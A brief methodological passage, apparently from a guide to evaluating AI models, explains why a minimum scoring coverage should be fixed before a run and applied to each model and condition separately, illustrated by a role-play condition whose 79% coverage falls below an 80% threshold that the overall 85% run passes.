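A study that sets a minimum coverage should choose it before the run and apply it to each model and condition separately. In the example, coverage is 85% over the whole run but only 79% under role-play. With a minimum of 80%, the run as a whole would pass, but the study couldn't publish a single rate for role-play or compare that condition with the baseline on scored responses alone.
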